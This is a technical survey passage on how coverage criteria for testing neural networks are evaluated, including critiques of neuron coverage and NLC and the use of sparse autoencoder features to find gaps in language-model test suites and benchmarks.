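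Latent-space coverage was more useful for building a balanced suite. Byun and colleagues scored how closely each suite's mix of steering angles matched the training data, with 1 as a perfect match. Random suites scored about 0.64, and suites selected by latent-space coverage scored 0.76 to 0.81. Choosing inputs the model was uncertain about found more failures but made the MNIST and CIFAR-10 suites less balanced in most cases. Adding latent-space coverage usually restored some balance.

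## Judging whether a criterion measures test quality

A coverage percentage is useful only if it predicts something that matters to testers or to the people who rely on the network, such as how many failures a test suite finds, how many different causes those failures have, or how many errors the network makes in use. Different causes matter because a hundred failures with one cause reveal little more than one does. Most studies have measured only the number of failures, and the early ones did so in ways that could make almost any criterion look good.

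### Suite size and adversarial images

Larger test suites usually cover more requirements and contain more failures, so coverage and failures can rise together simply because of suite size. Suppose a network gets 5% of inputs wrong and a criterion has 500 requirements. Each test meets one requirement at random, whether or not the network gets it right, so coverage carries no information about errors. The expected results are as follows.

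| Tests in the suite | Coverage | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.1% | 5 |
| 300 | 45.2% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 50 |

Across these three suites, the correlation between coverage and failures is 0.98, but among many suites of 300 tests each, it would be close to zero. A fair evaluation therefore compares suites of equal size.

*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect in a real network. An initial set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 images from the Carlini–Wagner attack raised coverage to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.50%. Anyone who had added only the adversarial images might have concluded that the criterion was good at detecting them.

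Using test sets of equal size doesn't remove every problem, because an attack changes the network's activations as well as its answer. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, separated the two effects by altering 1,000 test images with standard attacks while leaving the network's answers unchanged. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, these harmless images reached 463 buckets of distance-based surprise coverage that the training data had not, while the full set of 10,000 test images reached only 146. With a different attack, harmless images raised boundary coverage by 3.33 percentage points, while the ordinary test images did not raise it. The alteration itself therefore explains at least part of both criteria's apparent ability to detect adversarial examples.

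Adversarial examples are also only one kind of failure. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that a test suite built from them could miss ordinary but tricky inputs that no attack would produce. Developers also count coding mistakes and badly chosen training settings as faults, which coverage evaluations have mostly ignored.

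### Results with suites of equal size

Doubts about the criteria appeared early. In 2019, Li, Ma and colleagues published a four-page paper titled *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported little connection between coverage and resistance to attack across 100 networks. But a tester usually has one network and several possible suites for it, so comparisons between suites are more relevant.

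Chen and colleagues built suites of 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs, each mixing natural and adversarial inputs in a random ratio. They made 500 suites for each combination of network, attack and size, as well as suites with only natural inputs. They then calculated how closely coverage followed the share of adversarial inputs and the share of inputs that the network got wrong. The experiment used nine pairs of networks and datasets, with data that included photographs, driving scenes and spoken words.

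Five of the seven criteria counted neurons or their activation ranges: neuron coverage, top-k, k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage. These generally did not have even a moderate positive correlation with either share, though strong activation coverage did best. Requiring a moderate correlation is sensible because, with 500 suites, a correlation of 0.09 is statistically significant but accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

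The two versions of surprise coverage did better. The likelihood version had a moderate to extremely strong correlation on more than half of the nine pairs. However, surprise coverage measures how far inputs differ from the training data, and Yuan and colleagues later found that harmless alterations can raise the distance version. Such alterations may therefore explain part of the correlation in suites that mix natural and altered images. Chen and colleagues also found that surprise coverage performed unstably and that its settings were hard to choose. They had to ask its designers how to set the upper and lower limits of the buckets.

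In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied a different use of coverage, as a target for generating tests. They altered suites of 100 images with two attack algorithms, adding to each algorithm a term that favours evenly spread activations within a layer. This term switches on neurons that would otherwise stay inactive. They varied its weight to produce 2,095 suites for eight networks.

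They measured neuron coverage at four thresholds for eight networks and two attacks, which gave 64 results. Only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the attack's success rate, and 33 showed a negative correlation. The two strong correlations, 0.76 and 0.75, both came from the same digit classifier under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Under the other attack, the correlations for that network at the same thresholds were −0.16 and −0.10.

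The negative results partly reflect how the suites were made. The attack had to both spread activations and fool the network, and as the weight on spreading rose from zero to its maximum, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. This is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target for this kind of search, but weaker evidence about whether ordinary suites with higher coverage find more failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they do not consider neuron coverage useless, and that their warning concerns its use as an objective.

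*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares several criteria using one tool, DNNCov. It too reports that many of them are not very sensitive to how varied a suite's tests are or how well the suite finds defects.

### Counting distinct faults

The share of inputs that a network gets wrong is a poor measure of what testers have learned. Suppose two suites contain 100 tests each. One produces 20 failures, all on dark photographs of cats, and the other produces eight failures with eight different causes. The second suite gives developers more to fix, but it ranks lower by failure count.

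Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues try to count the causes of misclassification in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021). Like SAFE, the failure-grouping tool described earlier, their method groups misclassified images by features that a separate network extracts. They use VGG16 for this, add each image's correct and predicted labels to its features, and include misclassified training images. They count each group as one fault and discard images that fit no group.

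For LeNet-5 on MNIST, 1,215 misclassified test images and 8,055 misclassified training images formed 85 groups. Across six combinations of network and dataset, the number of groups ranged from 85 to 187.

To check whether the groups reflect real causes, Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained each of two networks on its original data plus 85% of one group, then tested it on the other 15%. They repeated this for each network's ten largest groups. The original networks had zero accuracy on these images by definition. After retraining, a 12-layer network averaged 67% on the group it had trained on and 28% on the other groups. The figures for ResNet-20 were 69% and 30%.

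The gap suggests that the groups correspond to different faults, though imperfectly. Retraining on the original data alone would have shown how much of the 28% came from retraining in general.

They used these fault counts to compare coverage criteria with three measures of how varied a suite's images are. These measures do not require running the network under test. To check that the measures work, they started with sets of 100 images from a single class and gradually replaced some with images from other classes to see whether the diversity scores rose.

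One of the three measures far outperformed the coverage criteria at finding faults and took less time to compute. The researchers concluded that existing coverage criteria are inadequate for choosing natural images that reveal as many faults as possible.

This comparison probably favours diversity somewhat, because it uses VGG16's features both to measure diversity and to define the faults. A suite that is varied in those features will tend to reach more of the groups built from them. A stricter test would define the faults with a different network, or plant known faults. Input diversity, like the latent-space grid of Byun and colleagues, also does not account for what the tested network has learned. Even so, a criterion that requires access to that network's weights and training data ought to outperform a measure that needs neither.

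In early experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between either kind of measure and the raw share of misclassified inputs. Researchers who rely on this share alone could therefore dismiss a useful criterion.

### Tests that no real input resembles

A test generator can raise coverage by producing images that the network will never receive in use. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) finds that methods which alter pixels without checking that the resulting images are valid waste testing time and inflate coverage. Its examples of invalid tests include distorted digits from DeepXplore and DeepConcolic. Berthier and colleagues extended DeepConcolic to generate tests for latent features.

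Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the realism of their generated images with two standard scores. Higher neuron coverage was associated with less realistic images in 44 of 64 results, and only one result showed a strong correlation in the other direction. Higher coverage also tended to make the network's predictions less evenly spread over the classes. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for higher coverage pushes images towards the classes that activate more.

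Dola's solution, input distribution coverage, first filters out tests that look unlike the training data. It then describes the remaining tests with a generative model's latent features, as Byun and colleagues do, but it counts combinations of three features at a time rather than all of them together. With seven features and five ranges each, there are 35 ways to choose three features and 125 combinations of ranges for each choice. That gives 4,375 combinations to cover, compared with 78,125 in the full grid. Each test covers 35 of the 4,375, so a few hundred well-chosen tests could cover them all.

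Dola reports that this score is more sensitive to the variety of features in a test suite than the criteria she compared it with. However, the filter can reject useful tests. An input can look unlike the training data because it is nonsense or because it is rare, and testers particularly want the rare ones, so somebody should look through a sample of the rejected tests.

### Neural coverage and its critics

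Yuan and colleagues wanted a criterion that treats the neurons of a layer as a group. Neural coverage (NLC) measures how widely a layer's activations spread, and how strongly its neurons vary together, without dividing anything into intervals. It uses the covariance of each pair of neurons, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For a layer of m neurons,

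NLC = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

and the score for the network is the sum over its layers.

In the worked network, the four inputs from the earlier relevance table give (h₁, h₂) activations of (4, 1), (4, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 9). The variances are 3 and 14.25, and the covariance is −6.5. The hidden layer's score is therefore (3 + 14.25 + 6.5 + 6.5)/4, or about 7.56.

#### Evidence in its favour

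Yuan and colleagues argued that a good criterion should rank certain test suites in a known order. They compared the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with two suites made of noisy copies of only 100 of those images, one with 100,000 copies and one with 10,000. The original test images should score highest because they are the most varied, followed by the larger noisy suite and then the smaller one. The table shows how much coverage each suite added to that achieved by the training data on ResNet-50.

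| Criterion | Real images | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 (points) | 2.15 | 4.54 | 2.52 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 (points) | 8.52 | 28.37 | 26.96 |
| Surprise, distance version (buckets) | 146 | 426 | 307 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Only NLC produced the expected order. Noisy copies of 100 photographs added more than three times as much k-multisection coverage as 10,000 different photographs, which suggests that this criterion does not measure thoroughness.

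They also used each criterion to guide a search that repeatedly altered images, for example by rotating them, blurring them or changing the lighting. The NLC-guided search produced 10,000 images for the CIFAR-10 network, and 8,716 of them caused errors, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 for random changes. On ImageNet the figures were 9,975 and 6,448. The random search had no limit on how far an image could change, which if anything should have helped it cause errors. The NLC-guided images also scored better for realism. These figures count errors, not distinct faults, but the NLC-guided errors on CIFAR-10 were spread more evenly over the classes.

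#### Can adding a test lower the score?

Kim and colleagues accept that the search experiment was well designed, but they argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped design surprise coverage, one of the criteria that NLC outperformed. Their main objections are mathematical, though, and anyone can check them.

Coverage should never fall when a tester adds a test. Adding the input (6, 1), with activations of (7, 4), to the worked network's suite changes the variances to 4.96 and 11.76 and the covariance to −4.24. NLC falls from 7.56 to 6.30, even though this unusual input doubled the output in the latent-feature example.

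Yuan and colleagues anticipated this, and their software updates the score only when it increases. The result therefore depends on the order of the tests. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tests are 10, −10, 5 and −5. If 10 and −10 come first, the variance is 100, and the software ignores the other two tests because they would lower it. If 5 and −5 come first, the software keeps all four tests and the variance ends at 62.5. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest on ImageNet and up to 4.22% below it on CIFAR-10.

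NLC also has no maximum, so it can't show how much testing remains. Yuan and colleagues reply that coverage of a network is not comparable to coverage of ordinary software, and that developers should push the score as high as they can. They suggest that a score that stops rising is a sign that tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour. But a score can also stop rising because the test generator can no longer produce new kinds of input.

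Another objection is that the sum over layers hardly reflects any layer but the last, which supplied over 89% of the total in every network that Kim and colleagues examined. Reporting each layer separately would solve this.

Kim and colleagues propose replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the activations fill. In the example network, the original four tests lie almost on a straight line, so the determinant is only 0.5. Adding (6, 1) raises it to about 40, a much better response to an unusual test. But a single neuron that never activates makes the determinant zero regardless of the other neurons, and inactive neurons are common in ReLU networks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the determinant shares NLC's basic problems as a coverage criterion.

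#### Is the expected order right?

Kim and colleagues also dispute the orderings that Yuan and colleagues used to judge criteria. They chose 100 images to represent the whole test set and made noisy copies of them. The average distribution of neuron activations for these copies was very close to that of the full set. The average distribution for copies of 100 images from a single cluster was over 140 times as far away. A suite of noisy copies is therefore not always less varied in the neuron activations it produces. However, similar average activations do not show that the copies would reveal the same failures as the full set.

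Their other counterexample uses mutants, versions of a network with a planted fault. A test suite "kills" a mutant if its results distinguish the mutant from the original. Of 101 mutants, ordinary test images killed 44 and harmlessly altered images killed 46. The difference is tiny, but Yuan and colleagues had assumed the altered images should score lower because they caused no errors. An alteration can move an input closer to the point where the network changes its answer, so the altered input may be a useful test even when the answer stays the same.

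### The missing evidence on relevance-based criteria

None of these studies provides much direct evidence about criteria that use relevance. Chen and colleagues tested none, and Harel-Canada and colleagues tested only neuron coverage. Yuan and colleagues left out Neuron Path Coverage because it needs the network's weights and because LRP did not apply to their image-generating networks. Neither reason would have prevented them from testing it on the image classifiers that made up most of their experiments.

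Kim and colleagues mention another relevance-based criterion, LidSA, which calculates surprise from neurons chosen by how much they contribute to the output. They do not test it either. The designers of Neuron Path Coverage made the earlier comparison between it and DeepImportance.

Xie and colleagues accept the criticism of earlier criteria. They say that nobody knew how activating another neuron related to the network's decisions, and that criteria should follow those decisions more closely. This is a reasonable argument for expecting better results, but it doesn't show that such criteria achieve them.

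Researchers could test whether relevance scores help DeepImportance by running it as designed, then again with the same number of neurons chosen at random from the same layer, leaving the clustering and the rest of the method unchanged. They would then compare how well each version predicts the distinct faults found by test suites of equal size. If the random version does equally well, the relevance scores add nothing to the criterion.

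### Is fault detection a fair standard?

Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research by Inozemtseva and others, which found that code coverage in ordinary software did not correlate well with finding defects either. Engineers still use code coverage because untested lines show them where to look. An empty section of a neuron's range is less helpful, since it may be impossible to reach and a person cannot easily tell what it represents.

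Kim and colleagues object to equating coverage with fault detection. A single test that exposes a fault has low coverage, and a suite of unusual cases may find many faults while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested. But they agree that coverage is meant to ensure that a suite can detect most faults, so a criterion still needs some connection with faults.

One recommended method uses a series of test suites, each containing all the tests of the one before, and checks how coverage changes as the suites detect more real or planted faults. This avoids arguments over which of two unrelated suites is better. But each suite is also larger than the last, so size becomes a confounder again. Researchers would need to compare the series with others that grow by the same number of randomly chosen tests.

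Researchers evaluate test criteria in widely different ways. Guo and colleagues, who searched for papers published between October 2017 and April 2025, call for standard benchmarks and list how coverage relates to the goals of testing as an open problem. Kim and colleagues add that the field still lacks a comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks.

Reliability in use is even harder to predict. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high neuron coverage may only mean that the test data share the training data's biases. In the earlier example of a hospital with different equipment, the tests could exercise everything the network learned without including any images from that equipment. To find such gaps, testers need a description of where the network will operate, which its activations on existing data cannot provide.

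### A checklist for a new criterion

1. Compare suites of equal size, and include randomly chosen suites as a baseline.
2. Report results for natural and adversarial inputs separately. Add altered inputs that leave the network's answers unchanged, to see whether coverage responds to the alteration alone.
3. Count distinct faults as well as failures, and define the faults by a method that the criterion does not itself use.
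4. Remove invalid inputs before calculating coverage, and have a person check some of the rejected ones.
5. Test several networks, including some that played no part in choosing the criterion's settings.
6. Confirm that adding a test never lowers coverage, that the order of the tests makes no difference, and that real inputs can meet most of the requirements.
7. If the criterion uses relevance, repeat the evaluation with random neurons in place of the relevant ones.
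8. Compare its results and running time with cheaper ways of choosing tests, such as picking varied images or those the network is least certain about.

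## Applying the procedure to language models

A language model accepts almost any text as input and can produce almost any text in reply, so it is harder to test than an image classifier. Testers have to rethink what to count inside the model and how to judge its answers.

### What changes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes separate activations for every token in every layer. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the Qwen developers, covers several models, including Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and passes 4,096 activations per token from each layer to the next. A 500-token conversation therefore produces about 74 million of these activations. A tester has to decide which tokens to include and whether one strong activation anywhere in the text is enough.

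Attribution also needs a definite output to explain. The model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a value. A tester can attribute the value of a single token, the difference between the values of two tokens such as "yes" and "no", or the total log-probability of a whole answer. These choices give different scores. For example, a hidden unit that makes the model reply in English affects the value of "yes" but may not affect the difference between "yes" and "no".

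The oracle is weaker too. Many questions have no single correct answer, so a person or another model has to judge each reply. Reusing the original label after a small change is also riskier than with pictures, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

Finally, single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron responds to both recipes and legal contracts, a recipe is enough to cover it, so the test suite may never include a contract.

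### Neuron criteria on language models

Researchers have nevertheless tried the neuron criteria on language models. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports how much coverage rises after adding reworded versions of existing queries. These tests are redundant, so they should hardly raise coverage. In the attention layers, they raised neuron coverage by an average of 3.16% of its original value, but raised the count of top-k patterns by 33%. The number of patterns had also grown too easily in large image networks.

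*LeCov* (2024) adapts neuron coverage to generated answers. One version counts a neuron as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold at any step during generation, and another counts it only if this happens at more than r steps. The difference is large for long answers. If a neuron exceeds its threshold on a random 1% of tokens, a single 300-token answer has a 95% chance of covering it under the first rule, but only about an 8% chance under the second with r = 5.

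*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, applying seven criteria to language models with up to about 7 billion parameters on tasks such as news classification and translation. It averages each neuron's activation over all input tokens, which keeps the computation manageable but can hide brief responses. For example, a neuron with an activation of 10 on one token and 0 on 99 others averages only 0.1.

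The main experiment started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 slightly altered copies that the model still classified correctly or 5,000 that it now misclassified. The table shows how many points each set added to coverage in decoder-only models, the type used in most chatbots.

| Criterion | Harmless changes | Changes that cause errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
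| k-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Neural coverage (NLC) | −1.9 | −1.3 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Strong activation coverage rises steeply, but nearly all of the rise comes from altering the text, whether or not the alteration causes an error. Across all the settings, error-causing changes added only about 0.3 points more than harmless ones (the paper gives both 0.28 and 0.32). Many of the differences are statistically significant, so they are probably real, but they are too small to be much use to a tester. NLC fell in all 13 cases in which the researchers added error-causing texts, which confirms that adding tests can lower it for language models too.

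The criteria were better at detecting variety in the inputs. They responded as expected to more widely spread inputs in 26 of 33 settings, and to a more even mix of classes in 30. When used to guide test generation, neuron coverage increased the yield of error-causing inputs by 4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction.

Ren and colleagues left out DeepImportance and Neuron Path Coverage, the two criteria that use relevance, because they considered LRP often impractical in testing and limited to classification models. The first reason is weak here, since they had full access to the models, and other researchers have written LRP rules for attention. The largest comparison on language models therefore did not test the relevance-based criteria.

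### How a sparse autoencoder supplies features

If single neurons respond to unrelated things, a tester might do better with latent features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns them from the activations of one layer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, describe the standard design. For a list of activations x, leaving out the constant terms, the SAE computes

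a = ReLU(W_enc · x)

x̂ = W_dec · a

The encoder W_enc gives each latent feature an activation. The decoder W_dec multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts both to make x̂ close to x. Two common methods keep most activations at zero. One adds a penalty to the training error, equal to λ times the sum of the activations. The other, called Top-K, keeps only the k features with the highest activations for each token.

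The collection of features is called the dictionary. For Qwen3-8B, *Qwen-Scope* provides a separate dictionary of about 65,000 features for each of the 36 layers, or about 2.4 million features in total. At most 50 or 100 features in each dictionary are active at once.

As a small example, suppose an SAE for the hidden layer of the network in the worked example has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.8, 0.6). The encoder takes the dot product of the activations with each direction and keeps only the highest score.

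| Input (x₁, x₂) | (h₁, h₂) | Scores for A, B, C | Active feature | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (4, 1) | 4, 1, 3.8 | A | (4, 0) |
| (3, −3) | (0, 9) | 0, 9, 5.4 | B | (0, 9) |
| (6, 1) | (7, 4) | 7, 4, 8 | C | (6.4, 4.8) |

In the earlier section, the principal component put the unusual input (6, 1) in the same interval as (3, 1), so the unusual input added no coverage. Here it activates its own feature. A trained SAE might not find these three directions, but having more features than neurons gives it room to represent particular combinations.

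### Attribution between features

Activation times gradient also works for SAE features, with the gradient taken along the feature's direction. The output of the worked network is 2h₁ + h₂, so each unit of feature C adds 2 × 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.2 to it. On (6, 1), C contributes 8 × 2.2 = 17.6 of the output of 18. The other 0.4 comes from the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the SAE did not reproduce. On (3, 1), feature A contributes 8 of 9 and the error contributes 1. A coverage criterion built on features does not measure behaviour that depends on the error.

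The same calculation works between layers. It multiplies an earlier feature's activation by the rate at which that feature raises a later feature's score. For (6, 1), x₁ adds 8.4 to the score of C and x₂ subtracts 0.4, for a total of 8.

Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, combine these steps for a single prompt. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features at each token and layer, the reconstruction errors and the output. Each arrow shows the direct contribution of one node to another. To make the contributions add up, the researchers replace the feed-forward parts of the model with a trained substitute made of sparse features, and hold the attention pattern fixed. They then remove weak nodes and arrows so that a person can read the graph.

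For the network in the worked example, the graph would have arrows of 8.4 and −0.4 into C, an arrow of 17.6 from C to the output, and one of 0.4 from the error.

Such a graph explains one answer to one prompt, so it has the same limits for coverage as a heatmap. A tester could collect graphs from many prompts and group similar ones, much as Neuron Path Coverage groups its paths. Because the attention pattern is fixed, the graphs still would not show why the model attended to one word and not another.

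### Building the criterion

With features and scores available, a tester could build a coverage criterion as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a dictionary for it.
2. Run a large, realistic set of reference texts through the model and keep the features that they activate.
3. Score each feature by its effect on a chosen output, using absolute values, and check a sample of the scores by ablation.
4. Set an activation threshold and a rule for combining tokens.
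5. Run the test suite, have somebody judge the answers, and mark the features that the correctly handled tests activate.
6. Add up the weights of the marked features and divide by the total.

Several earlier criteria included requirements that no input could meet. The reference texts in the second step avoid this problem, because at least one real text has reached every feature on the list. But the list will omit any behaviour that those texts never trigger.

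The reference set for the worked network consists of the four inputs from the earlier relevance table and (6, 1). The largest contributions of A, B and C on these inputs are 8, 9 and 17.6, which can serve as their weights. A test suite containing only (3, 1) and (2, 2) activates A alone, so it covers 33% of the features but only 8/34.6, or 23%, of the total weight. Adding (3, −3) raises these figures to 67% and 49%, and adding (6, 1) raises both to 100%.

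If the weights were average contributions instead, A alone would count for 47%, because it is active on three of the five reference inputs. The same suite scores 23% or 47% depending on which weights the tester chooses, and the tester has to justify that choice.

The list is just as sensitive to the threshold. A threshold of 5 would remove feature A, because its activation never exceeds 4, even though it produces most of the output on three inputs. Setting each feature's threshold as a fraction of its highest activation on the reference texts would avoid this.

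The number of tests limits coverage here, as it did with combinations of neurons. If a tester counts only the last token of each text and the SAE allows 50 active features, one test can cover at most 50 of the 65,000 or so features, and full coverage needs at least 1,311 tests. Counting every token of a 200-token text raises the limit to 10,000 features per test, so coverage figures are not comparable between reports that treat tokens differently.

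### Using features to find what benchmarks leave out

The attempts closest to this procedure measure the coverage of benchmarks, the standard test suites for language models. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) average each feature's activation over the tokens of each test item and add up these averages across the benchmark. They divide each feature's total by the average total for all features, so a coverage of 1 means that the benchmark activates a feature as much as the average feature. A feature counts as missing if its coverage is close to zero.

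The procedure was applied to Llama 3.1 8B, using features from layer 19 and ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and bias. Most features had low coverage and a few had very high coverage. Together, the ten benchmarks missed 314 features, about 1% of the dictionary. Several of these concerned the assistant explaining its own limits or why it needed more information. Individually, all but one of the benchmarks missed at least 30% of the features.

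That 30% is less serious than it sounds, because a mathematics test does not need to exercise features for cooking or football. Another language model judged which features were relevant to each benchmark, and the share ranged from 4.9% to 34.5%. A list of relevant missing features is more useful than the raw percentage, but it depends on the second model's judgement and on the accuracy of the features' short descriptions.

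The method identified compilation and computer security as among the least covered subjects in SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. This result is easy to check independently, because SWE-Bench draws on twelve projects, none of which is a compiler or a security tool.

Bohacek and colleagues also estimate how well the model performs where each feature is active, by averaging its scores on the test items, weighted by the feature's activation. If a feature has an activation of 3 on a question the model gets right and 1 on a question it gets wrong, the feature's score is 3/4. Features for politely refusing requests and for time periods had some of the lowest scores. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may only mean that the feature tends to appear in hard questions. The method also cannot find a gap in something the SAE does not represent.

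*Qwen-Scope* uses a simpler definition, in which a benchmark's footprint is the set of features active at the last token of at least one of its items. If coverage stops rising after a small part of the benchmark, the remaining items are probably redundant. The paper's example of redundancy is two problems, one about spools of thread and one about socks, that both ask for a percentage. Qwen's developers did this analysis themselves and have published the feature dictionaries so that others can repeat it.

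Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, define coverage for training data, but their definition would apply directly to tests too. A language model reads descriptions of the features and picks those relevant to a task. Some of these features are active in a large reference set, and coverage is the share of those that the new data also activate. A feature counts as active if its activation on any token exceeds a threshold.

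In toxic text detection, coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with the trained model's performance. The researchers also produced extra examples for 30%, 60%, 90% or 100% of the missing features. Performance rose each time, even with the total fixed at 200 examples, so the number of examples alone does not explain the result. This evidence is better controlled than the evidence for most of the neuron criteria, but it concerns what a model learns from examples and does not show that a test suite with higher coverage would find more faults.

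| Work | Features on the list | When a feature counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bohacek and colleagues | The whole dictionary | Average activation over tokens is above almost zero |
| *Qwen-Scope* | The whole dictionary | Active at the last token of any item |
| Li and colleagues | Relevant features that the reference data activate | Highest activation over tokens exceeds a threshold |

None of these definitions weights features by their effect on the model's output, so they all omit the third step of the procedure, which would use attribution. Li and colleagues come closest by filtering features for relevance, which removes, for example, a feature that responds to the word "According". But a feature's description can make it sound relevant to a task even if the model hardly uses the feature there.

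### Do different dictionaries give the same list?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features even if only their random starting values differ. Bohacek and colleagues describe the evidence on stability as mixed, citing Paulo and Belrose (2025) among others. If the features are unstable, retraining the SAE could change the list of coverage gaps even when the model and the tests stay the same.

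Weighting features by their effect should help. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) compared SAEs across random starts, models, layers and sizes. The features that recurred carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The others each had little effect, and many responded to rare surface details, such as particular wordings.

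As groups, however, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the activation space each time. The dictionaries apparently represent that region with different sets of directions. A tester could treat such a region as one requirement, but would then be more likely to miss a rare wording that triggers bad behaviour.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two large models that turn text into numerical summaries. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger size they tested. When the training texts came from different sources, pairs of dictionaries shared 26% to 59% of their features. If the result holds for models that generate text, a tester could build the list from features that recur across sizes. On their figures, that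 would still discard about 30% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000.

The sparsity rule also affects which features a sparse autoencoder learns. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several types of sparse autoencoder on handwritten digits. The type with a simple ReLU learned features that looked like whole digits, while the others learned pen strokes. A coverage criterion would therefore require tests to include different digits if it used the ReLU type's features, and different strokes if it used the others'.

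Bohacek and colleagues tried using an SAE from Gemma, a different model, to analyse Llama's results. The themes were similar to those found with Llama's own SAE, but the individual features did not match. Using another model's SAE would let testers analyse a model whose weights they cannot see, but the features would come from the other model's representations, so testers could miss gaps specific to the tested model.

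### Rewording a test can change what it covers

A feature on the list should stay active when the input is paraphrased. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-2, a small language model, in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. Features that were active at least half the time nearly always stayed active. Rare features, active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, stayed active 64.5% of the time when the SAE allowed 32 active features and 49.7% of the time when it allowed 128.

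This happens largely because Top-K keeps only the k highest-scoring features, so a feature that barely makes the list can lose its place after a small change in wording. After a paraphrase, 94.1% of the active features closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. A coverage rule could therefore require a feature to clear the cutoff by a margin, or to stay active in several paraphrases of a test.

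Allowing more active features made the reconstructed activations more accurate but the rare features less reliable. A tester who picked the dictionary with the smallest reconstruction error would therefore get a worse list of rare features, which are the ones a small test suite is most likely to miss.

### Random baselines and human concepts

Good reconstruction can also overstate the quality of features. Huang and colleagues cite work showing this, including comparisons with random baselines by Korznikov and colleagues (2026). In addition, large dictionaries contain so many features that some will match almost any concept by chance.

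Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, corrected for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE. They worked with image models and used existing human labels for attributes such as a bird's striped belly. Because an SAE may split one attribute across several features, they looked for the small group of features that together best matched each label.

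A feature could still match an attribute because it responds to something that accompanies the attribute, such as the background. The researchers therefore made pairs of pictures that differed in a single attribute and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. Among the measures they tried, only their matching score and this check reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

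A tester could check a coverage criterion in the same way by swapping in an untrained dictionary, much as random neurons would test DeepImportance.

Human concepts matter because a tester who finds an uncovered feature has to know what sort of text to write. The feature may correspond to nothing with a name, or to more than one thing, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of a feature that responds to both tigers and cars. Covering such a feature raises the same problem as covering a single neuron.

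Using a larger dictionary to give every concept its own feature is not a simple solution. In the image experiments, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably when the attribute itself changed. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized dictionaries, which would also give testers fewer requirements to meet.
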